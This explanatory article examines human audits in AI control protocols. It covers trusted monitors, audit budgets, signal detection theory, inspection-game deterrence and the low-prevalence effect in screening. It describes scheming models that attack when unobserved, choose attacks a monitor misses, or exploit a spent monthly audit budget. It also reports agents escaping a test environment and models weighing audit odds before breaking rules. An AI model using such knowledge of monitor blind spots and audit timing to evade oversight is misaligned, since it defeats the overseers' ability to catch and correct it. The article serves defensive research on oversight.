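# Rare attacks and limited human audits in the monitoring of untrusted AI

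## How human audits fit into AI monitoring, and why real attacks are rare in the queue

AI monitoring is the practice of checking what an AI model writes and does while it is in use, so that people can stop harmful behaviour or repair the damage. Most monitoring is meant to catch ordinary problems such as faulty code, leaked data, and customers who want help with a crime. A smaller body of work addresses the possibility that the model itself is working against the people who run it. A *scheming model* is one that hides aims its developers would reject and acts on those aims when it expects to get away with it. Developers cannot currently rule out scheming in their most capable models, so some plan to run them under a *control protocol*, a set of checks meant to keep a model's use safe even if it is scheming.

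In many control protocols, another AI model flags some of the untrusted model's outputs, and people audit some of those as the last check. This check may be weak because attacks, if there are any, are so rare among the audited outputs that auditors stop recognising them. Baggage screeners and radiologists face similar conditions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets well below 1% in both airport baggage checks and cancer screening, whereas laboratory studies of visual search typically put a target in half of the images. How far the comparison applies to people who audit AI, and what to do about it if it does, is in dispute.

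### From the untrusted model to the human auditor

The protocol treats the model that does the work as untrusted. Its outputs may be answers, changes to a codebase, or actions such as sending a message or running a program. An *attack* is an output with which the model deliberately tries to cause harm. An honest mistake that does the same damage is not an attack, though an auditor may have trouble telling the two apart.

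Each output passes to a *trusted monitor*, a model that the developer believes is not scheming and that scores how suspicious another model's outputs are. The trusted monitor is usually the weaker of the two, because a developer has better grounds for ruling out elaborate deceit in a weak model than in a strong one. But a weaker model also understands less of what it reads, so it misses some attacks and flags many harmless outputs. The developer sets a threshold on the suspicion score, and outputs that score above it go into the *audit queue* for human auditors, who decide whether each output they read is an attack. The *audit budget* is the number or share of outputs that people can examine.

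Google DeepMind has built a prototype of such a chain for its own coding agents. Most of the events the prototype flags come from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent (Shah and Flynn, *Securing the future of AI agents*, 2026).

### Why people read only a small share

The most obvious reason human audits are limited is volume. Google reported in *I/O 2026* (2026) that its products handle more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 160 hours a month reads roughly 3.2 million tokens, so reading all of that traffic would take about a billion full-time readers. Nearly all of it needs no check for attacks, but reading even one ten-thousandth would take about a hundred thousand people.

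*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company kept pace by routing work around its human reviewers, who did not get faster. Quality held up as far as the study could measure it, since developers reversed more changes than before but the number of reversals grew more slowly than the number of changes. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs but weaker evidence about attacks, because ordinary bugs tend to show up once the code runs, and a model trying to do damage would have reason to choose flaws that do not.

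Monitoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) is expensive even before a person reviews anything. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. Recording every reasoning step and tool use is already impractical at that scale, and running a second model over the record adds to the computing bill. The people who review the flags also need to know the business, because someone trained only to sort alerts can't tell whether an agent's judgment about a client was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend focusing the effort where the stakes are highest. They also cite the AI company Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis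 only on the small share that the light check flags.

Human audits come last in this sequence because people are the most expensive reviewers. Monitor designers therefore treat the amount of human attention available as fixed and tune the monitor to fit it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the audit budget as the maximum share of harmless traffic that a monitor may flag. It also notes that misuse is rare in the real world but not in the benchmarks that researchers build to study it.

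### What the whole chain catches

The *hit rate* of an observer, human or machine, is the share of genuine targets that the observer recognises. The *miss rate* is the share that the observer fails to recognise, and the two sum to one. What a developer ultimately cares about is the *end-to-end catch rate*, the share of all attacks that the monitor flags and an auditor then reads and recognises. It is a product of three numbers:

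end-to-end catch rate = monitor's hit rate × share of flagged items audited × auditor's hit rate

Each factor applies only to the attacks that remain after the previous one. The last factor is therefore the auditor's hit rate on attacks that the monitor has flagged, which may differ from the hit rate on all attacks. The attacks that a weak model flags may be cruder, and easier for a person to catch too.

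Suppose an untrusted model produces 100,000 outputs, 10 of which are attacks. The monitor flags 8 of the attacks and about 1,000 (1%) of the 99,990 harmless outputs. The audit queue then holds about 1,008 items. *Queue prevalence*, the share of items in the queue that are genuine attacks, is about 0.8%.

If auditors read the whole queue and recognise 93% of the attacks in it, they catch 7.4 of the original 10 on average. If they recognise 70%, they catch 5.6. If the budget covers only half the queue, chosen at random, they catch 3.7 and 2.8 respectively. Both recognition rates are illustrative and were not measured on people auditing AI. The attack rate is also invented, because nobody knows how often a scheming model would attack.

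When the share of flagged attacks that auditors recognise falls from 93% to 70%, the developer catches about 5.6 attacks, the same number as if the monitor had flagged 6 attacks instead of 8 and the auditors had still recognised 93%. Developers can test a monitor repeatedly on stored examples, so they would probably notice a decline of that size in the monitor, but the same decline in the auditors could go unnoticed for a long time. Even the best auditors can't catch the 2 attacks that the monitor missed, because those are among some 99,000 outputs that nobody reads.

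### Why the queue is mostly harmless

If one output in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches 8 attacks in 10 and wrongly flags only 1 harmless output in 100 should produce a queue that is more than 99% harmless. This often surprises people, because the monitor sounds accurate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described the problem in computer security, starting with the example of a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The same reasoning applies to the monitor, since attacks are as rare as the disease and it wrongly flags the same share of harmless cases. Neglecting how common a condition is to begin with,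 its base rate, is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then considered a small computer network that generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could mistakenly flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions and flagged harmless records at the same rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. The rate of false alarms on harmless records affects the officer's daily work far more than the detection rate does.

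The same is true of the AI example. If the monitor flagged all 10 attacks but still flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, the share of attacks in the queue would rise only from 0.8% to 1%. If it caught 8 attacks but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless outputs, that share would rise to about 7%. To make attacks half of the queue, it could flag no more than 8 of the 99,990 harmless outputs. A developer can shorten the queue by raising the suspicion score needed to enter it, but then some of the 8 attacks drop out along with the harmless outputs.

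Axelsson also thought that an officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even with enough time to investigate every one. He acknowledged that this was an extrapolation, since no one had run experiments on it in computer security. He relied instead on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that most people would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false.

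At ten minutes an item, an auditor gets through 48 items in an eight-hour day and meets an attack about once every two and a half days. Attacks are uncommon at that rate, but frequent enough for the auditor to remember what one looks like. If the model attacked in one output in a million instead of one in 10,000, and the monitor stayed the same, the auditor would read some 12,500 items for each attack and would meet one about once in a working year.

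There are two reasons to think the true rate is towards the low end. A scheming model, by definition, acts when it expects to get away with it, and one that attacked all the time would soon be discovered. Many of the models that developers monitor are also presumably not scheming. Their auditors will read only harmless items, and they cannot tell whether they find no attacks because there are none or because they have become worse at spotting them. One proposed remedy is the *seeded attack*, a known, harmless imitation of an attack that the developer places in the queue to test or train the auditors.

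### Two ways to miss an attack

An auditor's hit rate can fall because the auditor has become worse at telling attacks from harmless items, or because they can tell them apart as well as before but have become more reluctant to raise the alarm. The hit rate alone doesn't show which has happened. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, distinguishes between these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for people who oversee AI systems and have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

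In the theory, every item gives the observer some amount of evidence, pictured as a position on a line. Attacks tend to fall further to the right than harmless items, but the two groups overlap because some attacks look innocent and some innocent outputs look odd. Each group forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the curves is the observer's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the observer can tell attacks from harmless items, whatever the observer's leaning towards or against reporting attacks. The observer reports an attack whenever the evidence lies to the right of a chosen point, the *criterion*, written c, which measures how much evidence the observer demands. A higher criterion means more misses and fewer *false alarms*, which are harmless items that an auditor calls attacks.

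Put the zero of the line halfway between the two curves, so that attacks centre on +d′/2 and harmless items on −d′/2. The hit rate is then the part of the attack curve that lies to the right of c, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve that lies to the right of c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%. These are the formulas from *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* (Lages, 2024), with both curves equally wide. Real data do not always fit that simplification, but a single observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate are only two numbers, too few to estimate a third quantity for the difference in width.

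An auditor with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 0 recognises 93% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 7% of harmless items. Moving the criterion to 1 cuts hits to 69% and false alarms to 0.6%, but doesn't change the auditor's ability to tell attacks from harmless items. Hits would also fall to 69% if the auditor lost some of that ability, with d′ falling from 3 to 1 while the criterion stayed at 0.

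| Auditor | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 1,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% | about 67 |
| More reluctant | 3 | 1 | 69% | 0.6% | about 6 |
| Less able | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | about 310 |

In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticise research on sustained attention for relying on the hit rate alone, since a falling hit rate can reflect either lower sensitivity or a higher criterion for reporting. False alarms distinguish the two, because they rise when sensitivity drops and fall when the criterion rises. The method fails, they add, if false alarms were already close to zero at the start, because a further fall would not show. An organisation that wants to know why its auditors miss attacks therefore has to count the harmless items they wrongly report, and needs enough of them for the count to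 be informative.

A reluctant auditor can look like an improvement to the organisation. At a criterion of 0, the auditor reports about 74 of the 1,008 items in the queue, and only one report in ten is right. At a criterion of 1, the auditor reports about a dozen, and nearly half are right. Each report may set off an investigation, so the people who receive them will probably prefer the reluctant auditor. That auditor also misses about two more attacks, but nobody sees those misses.

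A d′ of 3 is also generous. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues tested human auditors who knew that half of their items were sabotaged. At one threshold, the auditors recognised 51% of the sabotage and raised false alarms on 31% of the harmless items, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. When detection is that hard, auditors miss about half of the attacks even if attacks are common.

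Neither formula includes the prevalence of attacks in the queue. An auditor with a given d′ and c recognises the same share of attacks whether attacks make up half of the queue or one item in a thousand. Rarity can therefore lower the hit rate only by changing the auditor's d′, c or both. A designer can ignore this possibility by assuming a fixed success rate, as *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in companies, does with values of 0.90 and 0.80. Some people think a small audit budget is enough even if auditors miss a fair number of attacks. Others expect rarity by itself to lower the hit rate because of the *low-prevalence effect*, the finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A third group accepts the effect but attributes it to a shift in the criterion, which they think the right conditions can reverse. A fourth group would rather give people less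 of the checking to do. These groups disagree about what the auditor's hit rate is when almost nothing in the queue is an attack.

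## The case that a small audit budget is enough

Auditors who miss three in ten flagged attacks may still be good enough. The monitor has already done most of the searching, and a short queue leaves auditors time to read each item properly. A developer who confirms even one attack can also act against the whole model, not just that output. Defenders of small audit budgets therefore care less about any one miss than about the chance that a scheming model gets through its entire deployment without any attack being confirmed. That chance can be small even if auditors miss attacks quite often.

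### Reading fewer items more carefully

In the example of 100,000 outputs, a random sample of about 1,000 would contain 0.1 attacks on average, while the same number of flagged outputs contains eight. If the suspicion scores are informative, auditors can do even better by starting with the highest-scoring outputs.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Anthropic in which they trained three versions of a model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and scored each transcript for worrying behaviour. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. Reading every transcript would have left less than four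 seconds for each, so the researcher read the ones with the highest scores. The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts almost always picked up the sabotage, but its averages and summaries obscured the evidence.

The auditor in this experiment overlooked some of the incriminating transcripts but still judged every model correctly, which was possible because the task was to judge models rather than single outputs. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and they made up three of the five models. The result is good evidence that an expert can detect sabotage by reading a ranked list, but it can't show how the same expert would do after months of finding nothing.

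The value of a single catch depends on what the developer does next. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that catching one confirmed attempt changes the situation so much that developers should count it as a success for their safeguards. They can withdraw the model, or study the attempt and improve their defences.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that a developer may respond on that scale. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind any of its most serious alerts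 if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, an auditor can stop a model without being certain that it did anything wrong.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI paused training again in September because the security upgrades it had made after the first incident proved insufficient. A break-in at another company is also far easier to confirm than a flaw in code that might be an honest mistake. If auditors recognise an attack but nobody can agree that it was deliberate, the model probably stays in use.

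### Catching a model that keeps trying

Suppose the monitor and the auditors together catch each attack with probability q, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. All n attempts then escape notice with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the end-to-end catch rate. With a monitor that flags 80% of attacks and auditors who read the whole queue, q is 0.744 if the auditors recognise 93% of the attacks they read and 0.56 if they recognise 70%. After two attempts, the chance of at least one catch is 93% with the better auditors and 81% with the worse ones. After three, it is 98% and 91%. The difference between the two sets of auditors shrinks from 18 percentage points after one attempt to about 7 after three.

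A very small budget also works against a model that attacks often enough. Auditors who read a random tenth of the queue have a 95% chance of catching at least one attack after 39 attempts at the higher recognition rate, or 52 at the lower. They would almost certainly catch a model that does its damage through hundreds of small acts of sabotage.

But an average of (1 − q)/q attacks succeed before the first catch. That is less than one if auditors read everything, but 12 to 17 if they read a tenth of the queue. Whether this is tolerable depends on the attack. If a single success does irreparable damage, the developer has to catch every attempt, and the chance of catching all n attempts is qⁿ. For two attempts, with auditors reading everything, it is 55% with the better auditors and 31% with the worse ones. Redwood Research notes that even if safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, a model that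 made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if nothing changed after a catch.

Small audit budgets suit slow attacks, such as an AI agent quietly spoiling a year-long research project, much better than fast ones, such as an agent sending a password to an outsider. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on the verification of agreements, defines a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. For the stolen password, the critical time is seconds, so an audit the next morning is too late, but for the research project it may be months.

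The formula also assumes that misses are independent, and they may not be. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested this by asking people to look for a letter T among Ls and showing them every display twice. If people miss 10% of targets each time, they should miss 1% both times if the misses are random and 10% if they always miss the same ones. The misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clear white on plain grey. When the letters varied in faintness and the background was mottled to resemble a mammogram, people missed some of the same targets again, mostly faint ones. Drawing a box around every letter reduced the repeated misses, but moving a dot or a frame around the display to spread people's attention did not. A monitor that marks the passages worth checking might help auditors in the same way, though the experiment did not test code review.

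A 70% hit rate can mean that auditors have a 70% chance of recognising any attack, or that they always recognise seven kinds of attack in ten and never the other three. In the second case, the formula still holds if a model picks a kind at random for each attempt. If it sticks to one kind, the chance of ever catching it can't exceed 70%, and after two attempts it is 67% instead of 81%. If the monitor has fixed blind spots too, the chance stays at 56% however often the model tries. A scheming model would have good reason to repeat whatever had worked before. Having several auditors vote would not help if they all overlook the same thing.

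### Deterring a model from trying

An audit can also be useful without catching anything, if the prospect of it deters the model from attacking. The theory of inspection games deals with this kind of deterrence. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following rules that it could gain from breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the theory began with studies of arms control in the 1960s and later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

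Say a violator gains b if nobody notices and loses f if the inspector catches it, while obeying the rules brings neither gain nor loss. If the inspector detects a violation with probability p, a violation is worth (1 − p)b − pf on average. That is zero or less once p reaches b/(b + f). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition, with different letters, for states that have signed a disarmament treaty. Detection requires the inspector both to look and to recognise the violation, so the threat of an audit deters the violator when

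audit probability × hit rate ≥ b/(b + f)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the right-hand side is 0.1. Auditors who recognise 93% of attacks then need a 10.8% chance of reading any given attack, and auditors who recognise 70% need a 14.3% chance. Because the monitor flags only 80% of attacks, the first group must read 13% of the queue and the second 18%. For a queue of about 1,000 items, at ten minutes an item, this would take one person about three days in the first case and four in the second.

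False alarms weaken deterrence because a model that obeys the rules still risks punishment. Suppose an auditor recognises 69% of attacks but also accuses 31% of harmless items, and a false accusation penalises the model half as much as a correct one. The audit probability needed for deterrence then rises from about 14% to 18% if people audit outputs at random, but hardly rises if a monitor chooses what they read, because very few harmless outputs reach an auditor.

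Flagging also has a drawback here. A model that could predict which attacks the monitor misses would choose one of those, so the audit probability has to be high enough to deter them too. Auditors would then have to read about 11% of the unflagged outputs as well, which in the same example is more than 10,000 items and roughly a year's work for one person. Deterrence with a small audit budget therefore depends on the model not knowing what gets flagged. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since it found that language models concealed more of what had influenced their answers under some ways of allocating audits than under others.

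Ticket inspectors in Munich had a similar problem. In Avenhaus's model of the city's public transport, a passenger gains nothing on average by dodging the fare once inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. The share actually checked in Munich was close to this. In theory the fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

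An audit that deters well also finds very little, so whoever pays for it is tempted to stop. In the basic inspection game, where both sides can change their behaviour, violations therefore never disappear. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) shows that each side's behaviour settles at a rate that depends only on the other side's gains and losses. A heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections and does not change the violation rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension between an AI model that solves problems and another that audits it, where stronger penalties discourage misbehaviour but also weaken the reason to audit.

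The usual solution is for the inspector to make a binding commitment in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits the idea to Maschler and reports that the inspected party then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. In some of these games, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. If a team used up its monthly audit budget by the twentieth and the model could find that out, the audits would deter nothing for the rest of the month.

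### Which models an audit can deter

Deterrence works only on a model that expects consequences and prefers to avoid them. A scheming model meets part of this condition by definition, since it attacks when it expects not to be caught. To be deterred, it must also have some idea of how likely an audit is and have something to lose if it is caught, such as the chance to pursue its aims later. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month may have little to lose. If the loss is only as large as the gain, b/(b + f) is 0.5, and the audit probability needed rises to 54% with the better auditors and 71% with the worse ones. Deterrence also depends on the hit rate the model expects, which may be higher or lower than the real one.

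*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives some evidence on how models respond to the threat of an audit. Twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that required environmentally certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Some models followed the rule almost regardless of the penalty, while others appeared to weigh the costs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a firmly worded rule every time when the instructions mentioned no penalty. It obeyed 34% of the time when they mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, and 100% of the time when they mentioned a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

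This is a problem for small audit budgets because it suggests that announcing a weak audit can be worse than saying nothing. But it is only indirect evidence about scheming, because the company, not the model, would have paid the fine, and in 96% of the violations across the whole study the models openly mentioned the rule they were breaking. Okamoto and colleagues show that some models take the odds of an audit into account, but not that any of them does so to protect itself.

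Penalties can also work on a model that does not fear being caught. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, without implying that the model consciously reasons about rewards. If developers train a model against the attacks that auditors catch, it may attack less often even if it never thought about audits. This effect depends on how often auditors actually catch attacks, not on their reputation.

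### How far the hit rate can fall

The case for a small budget remains strong when auditors are mediocre but weakens badly when they are very poor. The table again assumes that the monitor flags 80% of attacks and that the loss is nine times the gain. Its middle columns also assume that auditors read the whole queue and that misses are independent.

| Auditor's hit rate | Chance of at least one catch in two attempts | Average number of attacks that get through before the first catch | Audit probability needed to deter |
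|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 93% | 0.3 | 10.8% |
| 70% | 81% | 0.8 | 14.3% |
| 30% | 42% | 3.2 | 33% |
| 10% | 15% | 11.5 | 100% |

If auditors' hit rate falls from 93% to 70%, a developer can still deter the model by adding about one day of reading per 1,000 items in the queue. At a hit rate of 10%, no amount of reading would deter the model, because auditors see only the 80% of attacks that the monitor flags. With this monitor, deterrence is impossible at any hit rate below 12.5%.

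Small audit budgets therefore require auditors with a decent, though not necessarily outstanding, hit rate that holds up when almost everything they read is harmless. Successful deterrence makes this harder because it leaves fewer attacks in the queue. If rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, a successful audit programme will gradually make its own auditors worse, and a model that detects the decline will be less deterred from attacking.

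## The case that rarity itself makes auditors miss attacks

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the best-known demonstration that rarity makes people miss things. Twelve volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of see-through, overlapping objects on a noisy grey background, rather like X-rays of suitcases. They could look for as long as they wanted before answering.

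The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, they also became quicker to answer that there was nothing there. Their hit rates at the two extremes were 93% and 70%, the same as those of the better and worse auditors in the earlier examples. This suggests that a person can go from one rate to the other with no change in the task except how often a target appears.

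Experiments like this are laborious because, at a prevalence of 1%, a volunteer has to look at 2,000 pictures to see 20 tools. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that most of the work therefore relies on amateurs, since a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but can't read that many in an afternoon. Psychologists have since found the effect in many other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, driving hazards, items in baggage, signs of cancer in mammograms, and skin lesions.

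### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Haste from monotony does not seem to explain why people miss rare targets. On that explanation, when the answer is "nothing there" 99 times out of 100, people start giving it before they have finished looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target, so the monotonous answer was "yes". If monotony made people hasty, they should have rushed their "yes" answers, but these were no faster than usual. People did give more false alarms, as one would expect if they had come to assume that a target was present, and their rare "no" answers became much slower.

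In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied the prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The volunteers' criterion and the time they took to say "no" followed the wave, but their sensitivity and the time they took to say "yes" did not. A single bias towards "yes" or "no" can't easily explain this pattern, so Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence changes two separate settings.

In their account, the searcher looks at one object in the picture at a time and weighs the evidence that it is a target. If the evidence exceeds a set level, called the criterion, the searcher reports a target. Otherwise the searcher moves on to the next object, until the search reaches a *quitting threshold*, the point at which it no longer seems worth looking, and the searcher answers "nothing there". When targets are rare, the criterion rises, so the searcher dismisses objects they would otherwise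 have reported. The quitting threshold also falls, so the searcher leaves more of the picture unexamined.

A searcher therefore has to get past two obstacles to find a target:

hit rate = chance of looking at the target before quitting × chance of recognising it once looked at

Modest drops in both the share of targets a searcher looks at and the share of those they recognise can lower the hit rate a lot. If a searcher looks at 95% of targets and recognises 98% of those, the hit rate is 93%. If those figures fall to 85% and 82%, the hit rate is 70%. These numbers are invented to match the results of the tool experiment. The distinction matters in practice because lowering the criterion for reporting a target doesn't help a searcher who has already closed the picture.

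Studies of eye movements support the idea that people stop sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the role of early quitting in searches of moving displays. Other researchers think that many of the misses are hasty key presses, which people can correct if they get the chance. Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis concentrates on the criterion and on how feedback affects it. Few of these researchers doubt that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but they disagree about why, and therefore about how easy the misses are to prevent.

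### Radiologists and airport screeners

Volunteers looking for tools have little at stake and almost no training, so professionals might do better. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in the breast-screening service of a city hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with false names and dates of birth, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing that a particular case had been planted. The extra cases raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancer was still very rare.

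Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, but missed 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, seven were found by all six readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so the signs of cancer were visible in every case.

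The comparison is imperfect. In the clinic, each mammogram went to only one radiologist, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as one observer. The session also differed from the clinic in stakes as well as prevalence, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference, if it had any effect, should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic. The ideal experiment would raise prevalence in the clinic itself, which is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

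The radiologists also raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, although the difference may be due to chance. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic, compared with 1.8 and −0.3 in the session. A change of criterion large enough to explain the fall in false alarms would have raised the miss rate from 12% to only about 17%. So the radiologists seem to have lost some sensitivity as well, unlike Wolfe and Van Wert's volunteers.

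Early quitting could account for this. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on sustained attention, points out that an observer who stops attending for part of the time will produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. In the overall results, this looks like a higher criterion and lower sensitivity. A radiologist who doesn't examine part of an image would produce much the same pattern. But with only 50 healthy cases, the false-alarm rates are too uncertain to show how much each cause contributed.

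It is also uncertain how much of the problem in real screening comes from rarity. Breast screening misses an estimated 20% to 30% of cancers, and Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half of those misses. He adds that the cancers in the hospital study were fairly subtle. Rarity would presumably have mattered less if they had been obvious.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that airport screeners who, unlike the veteran radiologists, had just completed their training also missed more threats when threats were rare. CREST's *Detecting Rare Targets*, a guide from a British centre for research on security threats, concludes that prevalence affects people whatever their experience and training. The only trait it mentions as partly protective is a large working memory, which lets people hold more in mind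 at once.

Knowing that a target matters does not remove the effect either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, volunteers looked for several targets that differed in both prevalence and reward. Larger rewards for the rare targets helped, but prevalence still had more effect than reward on how well people searched.

### When only one kind of target is rare

In the mobile phone game *Airport Scanner*, players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for forbidden items such as guns, dynamite, scissors and large bottles. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used records of millions of these searches to study targets too rare for an ordinary laboratory experiment.

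The study compared 78 kinds of forbidden item. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each doubling of an item's frequency added about the same number of percentage points to its detection rate. Frequency alone accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in detection between kinds of item.

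Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that half of the bags contained a forbidden item. Overall prevalence was as high as in a typical laboratory study, and the players reported targets often, yet they missed nearly three quarters of the items in the rarest group. Mitroff thinks that people looking for many kinds of target notice how often each one turns up and give the rare ones low priority. He suggests that real screeners, who come across pocket knives and badly packed medicines far more often than guns, may become better at finding the less dangerous items.

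We can't tell from a game how much of this is due to rarity itself, because some of the rare items may have been harder to see and players had less practice at recognising them. But Wolfe and colleagues found a similar pattern in their laboratory experiments with tools. When they mixed targets of different frequencies, people missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. The last figure is worse than the 30% that people missed when all targets were equally rare. Including more frequent targets of other kinds did not help people find the rare one, and may have drawn attention away from it.

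The same problem arises in medicine. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but Mitroff and Biggs note that one warning sign, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%. A radiologist with a respectable average hit rate for cancer could still be poor at recognising that sign. The average would hardly reveal this, because it includes so few such cases.

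### Why this is not the same as fatigue

People also miss more the longer they monitor something, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Its study began in the Second World War, when British airmen searching for German submarines by radar noticed fewer of the blips on their screens as a watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on later research, puts the fall in accuracy at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower decline after that.

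The vigilance decrement is a change over the course of one session, whereas the low-prevalence effect is a difference between searches for common and rare targets that doesn't depend on how long the person has been at work. The signal in a vigilance task is usually brief, like the double step of the pointer, so anyone who looks away will miss it. In search tasks, the suitcase or mammogram usually stays on the screen until the person decides to move on. CREST's guide treats the two problems as separate, and says that when time on task does harm performance, the harm is equal for common and rare targets.

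The decrement and the effect of rarity call for different responses. Mackworth found that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decrement, whereas urging people to pay attention had no effect. A break would do much less about rarity, because targets are just as rare afterward. CREST also reports that people's long-term experience of how often targets appear influences them more than the last few trials or a forecast of what is coming. An auditor who has read thousands of harmless items is therefore still influenced by that experience after resting.

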